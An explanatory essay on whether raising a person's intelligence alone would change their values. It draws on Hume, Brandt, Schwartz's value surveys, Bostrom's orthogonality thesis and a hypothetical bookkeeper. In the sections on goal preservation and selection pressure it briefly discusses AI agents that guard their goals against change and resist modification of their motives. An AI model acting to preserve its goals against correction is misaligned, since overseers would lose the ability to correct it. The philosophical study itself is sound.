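# Would Cognitive Enhancement Alone Change What a Person Values?

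## What it means for cognitive enhancement alone to change values

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's intelligence, memory or capacity for reflection, whether by a drug, a device, a genetic change, training or ordinary schooling. People disagree about whether it would also change what the person values. Some expect a more intelligent person only to get better at obtaining what they already wanted. Others expect that thinking better would lead many people to want different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sharpened the dispute in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that possible artificial minds could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal.

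The evidence in humans is indirect, because nobody has greatly raised an adult's intelligence and then measured their values. The available tools are too weak to produce such a large increase. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) put the typical gain from biomedical enhancers at 10–20% on some test task, and thought it unclear how far such gains carry over from the laboratory to real work.

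### Intelligence, memory and reflection

Bostrom and Roache count perception, attention, understanding, memory and reasoning as the core faculties of cognition, and an intervention can improve one while leaving the others unchanged. For example, mnemonic tricks can improve performance on a specific memory task by more than 1,000% without improving reasoning.

Intelligence matters to values because it determines how well a person predicts consequences and plans. Memory determines which experiences, promises and people a person can recall when making a choice. Reflection means reasoning about one's own desires by asking why one wants something, whether it conflicts with other things one wants, and whether one still wants it after examining the desire. It is easiest to see how a gain in reflection could change values, but that gain is also the hardest of these to measure because intelligence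 tests do not require people to examine their own aims.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern general intelligence. They also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and verbal skill gained through learning. An IQ score shows where someone stands relative to other people. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average (85 to 115) and about 95% within two (70 to 130). A person with an average score who gained 30 points would therefore score higher than about 98% of people.

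Most of the evidence on intelligence and values is correlational. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together across a group. If r between IQ and valuing independence were 0.2, people 30 points above the average IQ would score, on average, 0.4 standard deviations above the mean on independence, which is about the 66th percentile. The two measures would share 4% of their variation (r squared), so IQ would be a poor predictor of how much any one person values independence, even if the pattern across the group were real.

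### Values, attitudes and traits

A final value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something they want because they believe it leads to something else they want. For example, a father may want money to pay for his daughter's training, and want her to flourish for its own sake.

Philosophers distinguish final value from intrinsic value, though Korsgaard (2012) says in *Two distinctions in goodness* that people often conflate them. In the terms of *A Distinction in Value* (1999), an object's intrinsic value depends on its internal properties. A widow may treasure a ring for its own sake because of who gave it to her, which is not an internal property of the ring. The distinction between final and instrumental value is the one that matters for enhancement, because a person should stop valuing something instrumentally once they learn that it does not lead to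 what they expected.

Psychologists use the same words differently. Milton Rokeach called modes of conduct such as politeness and courage "instrumental values" (Steinert, 2023, *Psychology and Value*), though many people value courage for its own sake. Shalom Schwartz, whose account of values is now the most widely used in psychology, drops this category. He defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life (Schwartz, 2023, *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*).

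A political attitude is narrower than a value: it is a judgement about a particular law, party or group, and it depends on beliefs about the facts as well as on values. In most of the national samples Schwartz compared, people who wanted citizens to have more say in government decisions put independence and the welfare of all people above power and security. In Israel, the people who most wanted this stressed conformity, security and tradition. Schwartz suspects this was because conservative groups detested the government's policies. If the same attitude can come from opposite values, a change of attitude after enhancement is weak evidence of a change of values.

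Values also differ from personality traits, which are lasting tendencies in how someone thinks, feels and acts. Values concern what the person finds important, so a shy man may admire boldness. Steinert notes that people justify their actions by their values but usually not by their traits.

### The two main questionnaires

Schwartz derived ten basic values from the needs of individuals, social interaction and groups. The table follows the definitions in his *Basic Human Values*.

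| Group | Value | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge |
| Openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
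| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one often meets |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

The ten form a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive and opposite ones conflict, so someone who pursues novelty will tend to undermine tradition.

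The version of the questionnaire that Schwartz proposed for the large cross-national European Social Survey has 21 short portraits of people. One describes someone who thinks up new ideas and likes to do things in an original way. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. Some respondents rate nearly everything highly, so researchers correct for this, for example by subtracting a respondent's average rating from each of their ratings. Someone who averages 4 and gives an item 5 gets a centred score of +1. A respondent's centred scores always add up to zero, so one can rise only if another falls. If a pill made a person care more about everything to the same degree, their centred scores would not change.

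Short scales are also noisy. In a study with Israeli students, Schwartz reports a reliability of 0.64 for security and only 0.37 for tradition, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent items. Noise shrinks correlations, so the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the IQ test had a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.30 between IQ and tradition would be observed as about 0.17.

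The other main measure comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that cultures build their moralities on a small set of shared intuitions. Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised the theory's questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, using data from 25 populations. The new version covers six concerns: care (avoiding harm to others), equality (equal treatment and outcomes), proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty (standing by one's group), authority (deference to legitimate leaders and traditions) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). Respondents rate how well each of 36 statements, six per concern, describes them. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) reports that the older version could be very unreliable, with reliability as low as 0.24 for loyalty.

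Atari and colleagues deliberately included many statements about emotional reactions in this questionnaire, because the theory treats moral judgement as fast and automatic. Someone who felt the same disgust as before enhancement, but had learned to overrule it, might therefore get the same score. The scores are also closely tied to politics. Musa and colleagues predict that conservative Germans will score higher on proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and treat that prediction as a check on whether the questionnaire works. It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether a person's moral concerns have changed or only their politics.

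Neither questionnaire asks why something is important to the respondent. A person who says it is important to be rich may want money for its own sake or for their children.

### The orthogonality thesis and the claims that go under its name

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have. For example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The thesis allows some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold very complex goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

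People use the name for at least three claims:

- The possibility claim: any combination of intelligence and final goals can exist. This is what Bostrom wrote, and Stuart Armstrong's later defence also argues about which minds can exist.
- The no-correlation claim: across people, or across minds in general, intelligence and values have no statistical relation.
- The no-change claim: if one person's intelligence rises, that person's values stay as they were.

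People often mistake the orthogonality thesis, a claim about what is possible, for a claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, and the word "orthogonal" encourages this mistake. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two small polls of readers. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and an early comment under the second poll probably influenced the answers, so the polls show that the confusion exists but little about how widespread it is.

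For human enhancement, the question is whether the no-change claim is true, and we can't settle that with the possibility claim. A person of almost any weight can have almost any blood pressure, yet gaining weight tends to raise blood pressure. Similarly, a brilliant person might be able to hold any given set of values even if becoming brilliant usually shifted values in one direction. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, and a pattern could easily hold inside that cluster but not outside it.

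Correlations between intelligence and values cannot by themselves show whether cognitive enhancement would change what a person values. If greater intelligence made half of all people more devout and the other half less devout, by equal amounts, average devoutness would be the same at every level of IQ and the correlation would be zero, even though everyone's values had changed. A correlation can also arise when raising IQ has no effect on values. Parents who fill a house with books might raise both a child's test scores and the child's tolerance, and children who prize independence might study more and so score higher.

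Bostrom's paper leaves open whether enhancement alone would preserve values in the case closest to the human one, a digital mind copied from a person. Bostrom writes that such a mind might keep some of the person's motives after enhancement, but that its goals could easily become corrupted during the copying or the enhancement. He also grants that there may be moral facts which motivate anyone who fully grasps them, and defends the thesis by pointing out that an intelligent agent might lack the faculty for grasping them. That defence works for machines in general, but it does not show that a person's values would stay the same if enhancement improved that faculty.

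### What "alone" means

Suppose a woman's IQ rises and nobody intervenes in her life in any other way. She may still finish a degree, change jobs and make new friends, and each of these can alter what she values. Schwartz cites research in which people whose jobs gave them freedom of choice came to value self-direction more and conformity less.

The total effect of enhancement is all the change in values that greater ability would cause, including change caused by what it leads a person to learn and do and whom it leads them to meet. The direct effect is the change it would cause if the person's education, social contacts, work and information stayed the same. In the simplest case, where effects add up, the total effect is the direct effect plus the indirect ones. In an invented example, a rise of one standard deviation in IQ leads to 0.5 standard deviations more education, and each standard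 deviation of education adds 0.2 to self-direction. The indirect effect through education is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the total effect is 0.25 and there are no other indirect effects, the direct effect is 0.15.

The boundary between direct and indirect effects is least clear for information, because a cleverer reader gets more out of the same newspaper. It seems best to count whatever a person works out from facts already in front of them as part of the direct effect, which would otherwise exclude thinking. New facts that they go and find would then be part of the indirect effect.

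"Alone" in the strong sense refers to the direct effect. A government considering a safe enhancement drug would presumably care more about the total effect, since people who took the drug would go on living their lives.

### One person, thirty points

Ruth is a hypothetical bookkeeper at a family-owned mill. Her IQ rises from 100 to 130. She wants her daughter to do well, is loyal to the mill's owners, keeps the customs of her church and likes to make up her own mind.

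A simple formula helps to separate what might happen to her. Let the worth of an action a, in Ruth's eyes, be

U(a) = Σ p(o | a) × [w₁v₁(o) + w₂v₂(o) + …]

Here p(o | a) is how likely she thinks outcome o is if she does a, each v is how far the outcome satisfies one of her final values, and each w is the weight she gives that value. Enhancement could change her beliefs (p), her weights (w) or the list of things she values (the v terms). It could also bring to mind actions she had never considered.

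Ruth used to keep her savings in cash, but now she sees what inflation will do to them and buys bonds. She also stops supporting a tariff that she had thought would protect her daughter's job. Her goals are the same, and only her beliefs about how to achieve them have changed.

Her loyalty to the owners is a harder case. She was loyal because she believed they had mortgaged their house to keep the mill open in a bad year. She can now work out from the ledgers she has handled for years that they did not, and her loyalty ends. If she valued repaying sacrifice all along, she has only learned that these people made none, and her final values are intact. But she may have come to care about the family for its own sake, even though her caring depended on her believing the story. In that case, she has lost a final value. Ruth herself might not know which description is right.

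Her beliefs about the church customs and their consequences have not changed. She used to give way when the customs clashed with her own judgement, but she no longer does. She still cares about both, but she now gives her judgement more weight relative to the customs.

Then she opens her daughter's geometry book, follows a proof for the first time, and finds that she wants to understand more proofs for their own sake. This looks like a new final value, but if she had always loved puzzles, geometry might only be a new source of an old pleasure. New final values seem to arise in ordinary life. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child, expecting to value it for its own sake, though they may not like children at the time. Elsewhere he suggests that posthumans, beings with at least one capacity far beyond the present human maximum, might come to hold values that nobody can now appreciate.

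On a strict reading, values change only when final values or their weights change; on a loose reading, a change in instrumental values also counts. One test for a change in the strict sense is to imagine the earlier and later Ruth with the same beliefs and options, and ask whether they would still choose differently. The test works well for the bonds and the church but badly for geometry, because the earlier Ruth could not have followed the proofs, and it is unclear what it would mean to give her the later Ruth's understanding and nothing else.

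| Kind of change | Strict reading | Loose reading | Likely trace in Schwartz's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| New means to old ends | No | Yes | Often none, though ratings of money or success may shift |
| Loss of a value that rested on a false belief | Only if she held it for its own sake | Yes | Perhaps a small drop in benevolence, which includes loyalty |
| New weights among old values | Yes | Yes | A clear shift, if it is large enough |
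| A wholly new final value | Yes | Yes | More weight on a value already in the list |

On the questionnaire, Ruth's geometry would count as slightly more self-direction, because curiosity falls under that heading. Schwartz has some evidence that the questionnaire's fixed list of ten values is nearly complete. Researchers in 18 countries added values they thought were missing, and the additions fitted under the existing ten. This suggests that the list works for people who now exist, but it gives much less reason to think the list would cover someone whose abilities had moved far outside the present range.

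## Arguments that intelligence leaves values where they are

The classic argument for expecting better thinking to leave final values unchanged comes from the philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act and cannot hold back a passion, a word he used for desires as well as emotions. He was opposing earlier moralists, who had praised people for letting reason rule their passions.

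### Hume on reason and desire

On Hume's account, reasoning either works out abstract relations, as in mathematics, or finds causes and effects. Mathematics alone doesn't motivate anyone. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and needs to know how much that will take. Causal reasoning also needs an existing desire. Someone who expects pain from a thing wants to avoid it, and reasoning extends that aversion to whatever would cause that thing. If a person cares about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other will not make them care.

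Hume then argues that reason cannot restrain a passion. Only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and if reason could supply one, it could also move a person to act, which he has just denied. So when a man stops himself from hitting someone, another passion must be holding him back. Hume thinks people miss this because some passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that they feel like reasoning.

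Hume also argues that reason cannot correct a passion such as anger, because a passion cannot be false. An idea is true if it matches what it represents, but anger no more represents something than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. He therefore wrote that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. Interpreters disagree about whether the argument is sound, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. One objection is that people are usually angry about something, such as an insult, and can be wrong about whether it happened. Hume answers that the judgement is mistaken in such cases, and the passion merely follows it. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops longing for it once somebody convinces him that it isn't.

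In the later *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Such a chain of reasons has to end in something the man wants for its own sake, and Hume thinks that only feeling can supply it. Hume also contrasts Oedipus, who did not know that Laius was his father when he killed him, with Nero, who knew that Agrippina was his mother when he killed her. A sharper mind might have saved Oedipus from his mistake. On Hume's view, it would not have helped Nero, who had all the facts and in whom fear, revenge or self-interest outweighed humanity.

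Even if Hume is right, enhancement could change what Ruth, the bookkeeper, wants. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he grants that reason can excite a passion by revealing that a suitable object for it exists. This fairly describes what happened when Ruth followed her first geometrical proof. She already had the capacity to enjoy proofs, but she would never have discovered it without reasoning.

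Enhancement might also change which of her passions prevail. Hume describes strength of mind as the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones, and he later says that what people popularly call reason is a calm passion that takes a distant view. Someone with a better memory and more foresight presumably keeps the distant view in mind more of the time. Her calm concern for her daughter's future might then prevail over her temper more often, and it is hard to say whether she now weighs her values differently or has only become better at acting on the weighting she already had.

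Hume's argument is also about reasoning, while a drug or an implant physically changes the brain. A pill that sharpened memory might dull anger as a side effect, and nothing Hume says rules this out.

Bostrom draws support from Hume but does not depend on him. He points out that even if some beliefs can motivate people without desire, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. He also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pleasure and pain on every future day except Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning is most of what Bostrom means by intelligence. For human enhancement, a lot then depends on which ability improves. If only the man's planning improved,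 he would presumably satisfy the same preference more effectively, but if his capacity for reflection improved, he might start to question why he treats Tuesdays differently.

### Would people protect their present goals?

Bostrom separately argues that an agent has a reason to prevent its final goals from changing, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. This argument applies only to final goals.

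A hypothetical conservationist expects to save 100 hectares of marsh over her career. A drug would make her clever enough to save 130, but there is a 30% chance that it would make her stop caring about marshes and save none. If saving marsh is all she wants, she should refuse the drug, because it would lower her expected total to 0.7 × 130 = 91 hectares. She should accept only if the risk of losing her goal is below about 23%.

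This argument is about what Ruth has reason to do, and it is little help in predicting what the drug would do to her. Her motive would support a prediction only if she also had some way to keep her goal fixed. A program whose goal sits in one place in its code could copy the goal before upgrading itself and check it afterwards. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* lists humans among the agents that have no clear and separate utility function, meaning a rule that scores every outcome by how much the agent wants it. Ruth cannot copy her loyalty as the program copies its goal. She can take vows, write a letter to her later self or spend her time with people who share her convictions, but all of these are unreliable.

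Bostrom concedes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are. If so, some apparent changes would be discoveries of what they already valued. But he also accepts that people sometimes change their values on purpose. His example is a couple who expect to love a child they do not yet want. They may want to become people who care about someone else for that person's own sake, or they may want the experience of being parents, which brings the change with it. Other people want to resolve conflicts among their goals.

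His general exceptions to goal preservation also fit human life rather well. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It may come to value keeping promises for its own sake so that others will trust it, or change its goals because other people want it to. People do all of these things, so the wish to preserve one's goals is probably only one human motive among several, and often a weak one.

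*Are we all misaligned*, an essay on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, gives the example of a friend who recommends a book and says it will change you as a person. You do not worry about preserving your goals, but a religious fanatic might, and might refuse to read it. If people differ in this way, those who most want to keep their values would be the least likely to volunteer for enhancement, and volunteers' values might change more than other people's would.

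The same essay suggests that if someone changes their core values in light of new information, those values were by definition never their final goal. This definition would protect the claim that final goals do not change, but only by making it impossible for any evidence about enhancement to count against it. It would also imply that a man who prayed every day for forty years for love of God, and then lost his faith after reading a book, had never valued God for his own sake.

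### Armstrong's varied scientists

Armstrong opens his defence of the orthogonality thesis by observing that scientists and mathematicians, the stereotype of high intelligence, have had politics and morals "all over the map". Oppenheimer was on the left and von Neumann on the right. Darwin was humanitarian, Newton vindictive and Edison belligerent in business. His examples of scientists who did evil include Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician, and Shirō Ishii. Armstrong says these cases "hint" that high intelligence does not strongly affect ethics.

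The hint is weak. He picked the examples for their variety, and scientists' values could vary widely even if their average differed from everyone else's. Suppose scientists scored half a standard deviation above everyone else on some humanitarian value, with the same spread. About three in ten of them would still fall below the general average, so examples like Newton would be easy to find. The list also doesn't show whether intelligence affected these people's values, because nobody knows what someone like Newton would have valued with an ordinary mind.

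Armstrong then describes the range of human motives, from those of saints and firefighters to those of serial killers and people who eat parts of themselves. He uses this range to argue that AI designers could give a machine of human-level intelligence a huge variety of goals, since they could presumably copy any goal that some human has had. The examples support that claim well, but they are weaker evidence about enhancement because, as he says, intelligence doesn't vary much in this part of his argument.

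One of his remarks even counts against the stability of human values. He imagines a mind that pursues a goal only because it is under threat, like a man with a gun to his head. If that mind were anything like a human's, he writes, it would soon make the imposed goal part of its own motivation, much as hostages develop Stockholm syndrome. If people come to value means as ends this easily, enhancement could change a person's final values just by changing how they spend their days.

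Armstrong argues only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist. He says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and he sets aside exceptions much like Bostrom's, namely goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for an agent to work with. He also leaves aside whether an agent's goals and its intelligence are independent "in any dynamical sense", an idea he thinks might be hard even to define.

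This restriction is important here because enhancement takes one person from one state to another. Suppose 100 people take a drug, of whom 50 are devout and 50 are not. Afterwards, 20 of the devout have lost their faith and 5 of the others have become devout. A quarter of the group has changed, and the number of devout people has fallen from 50 to 35. Armstrong's thesis still holds, because the group includes both highly intelligent believers and highly intelligent unbelievers. It would also hold if nobody had changed. Anyone who cited Armstrong to show that enhancement preserves values would be making an unjustified leap much like the one that *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes.

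Armstrong argues against convergence, the idea that all superintelligent machines would end up with a small set of goals. An AI that was improving itself would try to keep its goals, so convergence would have to happen even to agents that foresaw it and did everything they could to avoid it. This objection is much weaker for people, who have no reliable way of keeping their goals and may not want to. But Armstrong also asks why, if goals turn out differently from what was intended, anyone should expect them all to turn out the same. Likewise, enhancement might change what everyone values and still leave people disagreeing as much as before.

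### Does the thesis hold among humans?

Participants in a LessWrong discussion asked whether orthogonality is at least roughly true of people. They had more anecdotes than data. Some thought that clever people were nicer, and others saw no connection. One noted that clever people are less often convicted of crimes, but this may have nothing to do with their final values. They may be harder to catch, earn enough not to need to steal, or find a complicated legal solution where others see only an illegal one.

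What people can understand affects what they pursue. Some plans appeal only to people who cannot see why they would fail, such as a utopia in which everyone works for nothing. This is a difference in means, and it should disappear as people get better at predicting. Other goals, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, are open only to people who can understand them. That looks more like a difference in ends, though a love of mathematics may just be curiosity applied to more subjects.

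Another participant replied that a correlation among humans would be very weak evidence about the thesis, because it would only reflect how people happen to be distributed within a small region of the space of possible minds. This is right as a defence of Bostrom, but by the same reasoning, the existence of strange minds elsewhere in that space tells us little about humans, and enhancement would start from a human brain.

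One commenter suggested that more intelligent people should disagree less. Many of the values people live by come from blind faith or tribal loyalty, which can attach to almost any doctrine, while people's basic evolved desires are much more alike. If reflection removes the doctrines and leaves the desires, people who reflect more should resemble each other more. The commenter admitted that very intelligent people can have massive blind spots, and wondered whether rationality mattered more than intelligence.

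The suggestion assumes that doctrines can be removed without changing the desires beneath them. That may be true of a man who supports a party only because his neighbours do. It is less plausible for someone who grew up in a faith and now loves it for its own sake, because that love may survive learning where it came from. Shared desires also need not produce agreement, since two people who both want status above all have the same final value and may well be enemies.

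### Obliqueness

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis (2024) is that greater intelligence tends to change values without making them fully converge across minds. Taylor is arguing against a stronger claim than the one Armstrong defends. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguishes two versions of the claim. The weaker is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal, and the stronger is that making such an agent is no harder than pursuing its goal. In support, he imagines an alien who pays a million dollars in new wealth for each paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, so intelligence seems able to serve any goal. But they would do it for the money, and the example doesn't show that their deeper goals would stay the same if they became much cleverer.

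Taylor's main point about humans is that the brain does not seem to have separate parts for beliefs, which thinking updates, and values, which thinking leaves untouched. People acquire many of their values through language and revise them by arguing and reflecting. A liking that feels basic may already include lessons from experience, as when someone "just likes" a street where nothing bad has ever happened to them.

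There is also a mathematical difficulty in separating the two. Let p(s) be how likely a person thinks state s is, and u(a, s) how good they think action a would be in that state. Multiply each probability by some positive number k(s), chosen so that the probabilities still add up to 1, and divide each value by the same number:

Σ p(s) u(a, s) = Σ [k(s) p(s)] × [u(a, s) / k(s)]

Two different sets of beliefs and values lead to the same choices if they give every action the same expected value. For example, Tom thinks there is a 10% chance of a flood. Ann thinks it is 20%, but she cares half as much as Tom about how things go in a flood and one eighth more about how they go otherwise. These differences cancel out, so they will make the same decisions about flood insurance. If a person bought more insurance after enhancement, we could not tell from their purchases alone whether their beliefs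 or their values had changed.

Taylor regards this as one of the weaker arguments, and researchers can partly avoid the problem by asking people how likely they think a flood is. The point about the brain seems more serious for humans, but it shows only that values could change when thinking improves. Taylor leaves open how much they would. Even without a clean division in the brain, a person's values might change very little after a gain of 30 IQ points.

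Taylor also argues that people who think harder about values tend to notice symmetries and adjust their values to match. For example, a man who gives to flood victims in one distant country may see no relevant difference between them and victims in another, and start to care about both. Taylor observes that some counterintuitive ethical conclusions are more popular among people who have thought about them for a long time. This is weak evidence, since people who find such conclusions attractive are also more likely to spend years thinking about them.

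### Selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts Taylor's point and goes further. It grants that intelligence does not imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible, but rejects the expectation that a mind able to reflect on and improve itself would stay bound to a narrow goal it happened to pick up in training.

The argument is that, over time, competition should tend to favour machines whose goals promote more intelligence. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changed completely, and it would have to resist improvements to its own motives. Rivals that valued intelligence and power directly would have neither problem. The author admits that a machine with a stupid goal might win once, early, and shut down all competition, and treats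 this as the main crux. A reader separately objected that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and that fast, numerous, simple agents might beat sophisticated ones.

The selection argument has little direct bearing on Ruth, whatever its merits for machines, because nobody is going to replace her with a more competitive version if she still cares about her church. Selection changes which agents survive in a population, and it can do so without changing any agent's values. If ambitious people prospered after enhancement and contented people did not, ambition might spread without anyone becoming more ambitious.

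The essay contains some human evidence. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet they use birth control, found monasteries and worry about the welfare of animals. An urge to explore the next valley has become a project to map the oldest light in the universe. The author writes, "When cognition scales, goals generalize." But people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without telescopes or category theory, so accumulated knowledge and institutions probably explain much of the change, which would then be at most part of the total effect of intelligence. It is also unclear whether the astronomer has a new final value or an old curiosity with a bigger object. The author says that evidence that reflection fails to unsettle narrow goals in humans would count strongly against the essay, so that part of the view is testable.

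### Values whose concepts dissolve

People describe what they value using concepts that depend on their beliefs about the world. If they come to understand the world better, some of those concepts may no longer refer to anything.

People arguing about this online have cited two cases. Physics students do not usually change their taste in art when they learn, in their first quantum mechanics course, that matter is nothing like what they had imagined. But people who stop believing in God can change their goals a great deal.

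Whether a value survives a new understanding of the world seems to depend on whether the thing valued still has a place in it. Quantum mechanics gives a student a new account of what a painting is made of, but the painting still exists, and she can go on caring about it without redefining what she cares about. Someone whose final value was to please God can't do the same if she concludes that there is no God, because nothing she does would then please him more than anything else. When she calculates the worth of each action, the term for pleasing God is always the same, so it cancels out and her choice depends entirely on her other values.

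Hume would say that reason had corrected the woman's judgement. He calls a passion unreasonable, loosely speaking, when it rests on the existence of something that does not exist, and he says that such passions give way as soon as the person sees the mistake. But the woman has lost something she wanted for its own sake, and on the strict reading this is a change in her final values. One could also argue that she still has the value and merely has nothing to apply it to. She might even tell a friend that she would still serve God if she thought there was one.

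Some concepts fall between these cases, and a better understanding would change them rather than keep or delete them. Suppose a man cares about his own survival and has always assumed that he is the same person from year to year because he is made of the same matter. He then learns that his body constantly replaces its atoms. He might decide that survival consists in continuity of memory, or in having the same living body, or that it matters less than he thought. The facts about atoms do not determine which conclusion he should reach, so two people who began with the same wish to survive could end up wanting different things without either making a mistake in reasoning.

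The physics student's case is weaker evidence for stability than it seems. She learned new concepts without becoming much more intelligent, so her case tests only whether new concepts change values, not what else greater intelligence might do. The loss of faith has the same limitation, since people can lose or find faith with no change in IQ. Enhancement would change values by this route only if it led a person to a new picture of the world that left out something they cared about. The change would count as part of the direct effect if Ruth reached that picture by thinking through what she already knew, but only as part of the total effect if she reached it through books she couldn't follow before.

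## Arguments that clearer thinking would change what people want

Hume accepted that people lose a desire when they discover that it rests on a false belief. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt argued that people would also stop wanting some things they now want for their own sake if they thought about the relevant facts often and vividly enough, even if they already knew those facts. Other philosophers make stronger claims, either that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires or that good reasoners come to see moral truths and act on them.

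### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy, though it needs no therapist. A person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), this information includes everything available from the science of the person's day, and the person should be alert and have no doubt that it is true. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* explains that Brandt took the idea from therapies that change behaviour but kept only the parts that work through facts and logic. He excluded rewards, punishments, relaxation exercises, evaluative language and the influence of admired people because they could bring in somebody else's values.

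Brandt was mainly interested in what people want for its own sake. To test for this, a person sets aside all thought of a thing's consequences and sees whether they still want it. Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive the procedure, and rational otherwise.

Brandt used the psychology of learning, as Piper summarises it in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, to explain why a desire might fade. People are born liking some things and disliking others. If a neutral thing often accompanies a pleasant one, they come to like it too, and the liking spreads to similar things. They can unlearn a desire in three ways. In counterconditioning, they repeatedly experience the thing with something unpleasant. In inhibition, they keep meeting it without the pleasant thing that used to accompany it, until it no longer attracts them. In discrimination, they remind themselves how it differs from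 the similar things they like. Aversions fade in the same ways, with pleasant and unpleasant reversed.

Brandt identified four kinds of desire that he expected to fade, and Piper gives examples of each in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. A man wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents long for him to be financially secure, when they care more about his happiness. Someone looks down on a low-prestige job because of their culture, without having tried it. A woman bitten by one dog assumes that all dogs bite. A person who grew up poor is driven to accumulate wealth. The first case looks like an ordinary mistake about means, but the others can involve things people want or avoid for their own sake.

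The example of the low-prestige job shows how the process is supposed to work. Martin, a hypothetical teacher who dislikes teaching, can't bear the idea of becoming a plumber. When he was small, his father spoke of plumbers with contempt. The tone upset him, and he came to feel the same discomfort at the thought of plumbing, and later of roofing. He feels it even when he ignores the pay, the hours and what his friends would think.

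Each evening, Martin pictures a plumber's day in detail, including the blocked pipes, the puzzles and the relief of a family whose heating works again. He also reminds himself that his father never knew a plumber. The thought of the job now comes without the contempt (inhibition) and often with something he enjoys (counterconditioning). He notices that fixing a boiler is unlike the drudgery in his father's stories (discrimination). If each evening removed a tenth of the remaining aversion, about 4% (0.9³⁰) would be left after 30 evenings, and Brandt would say that the aversion had been irrational. If it stopped shrinking at half its original strength, however long Martin went on, Brandt would have to accept the remaining half as rational.

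Brandt accepted that some desires are so firmly learned in childhood that nothing can extinguish them, and he counted them as rational. Sennett thinks this classification is a serious mistake, because an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job, family and friends might then have a rational desire to drink. He suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that facts do not affect. However these desires are classified, enhancement could not change them through clearer thinking, and nobody knows how much of what people value consists of such desires.

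Piper also doubts that the other desires would fade. A rich woman who thinks about her poor childhood may feel proud of how far she has come and want wealth even more. Brandt's evidence doesn't settle this, because the therapies he drew on combined facts with other methods. If patients improved after they practised relaxation and heard facts from a therapist they admired, the facts themselves might have contributed little.

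Brandt gives one reason to expect enhancement to change what people want. He admits that people cannot hold all the outcomes of a choice in mind equally vividly, and that this limit keeps them from being ideally rational. In an example from Piper, a 20-year-old knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but 60 seems too far away to worry about. She already has the information but cannot make it vivid, and a better memory and imagination might help her do so.

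However, Martin's change depended more on spending a month of evenings on the exercise than on having a higher IQ. Piper argues that Brandt has described how to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. Martin's change does look more like getting over a phobia than like reaching a conclusion. If he were more intelligent, he still might never try the exercise, and a better memory might even preserve his father's tone of voice.

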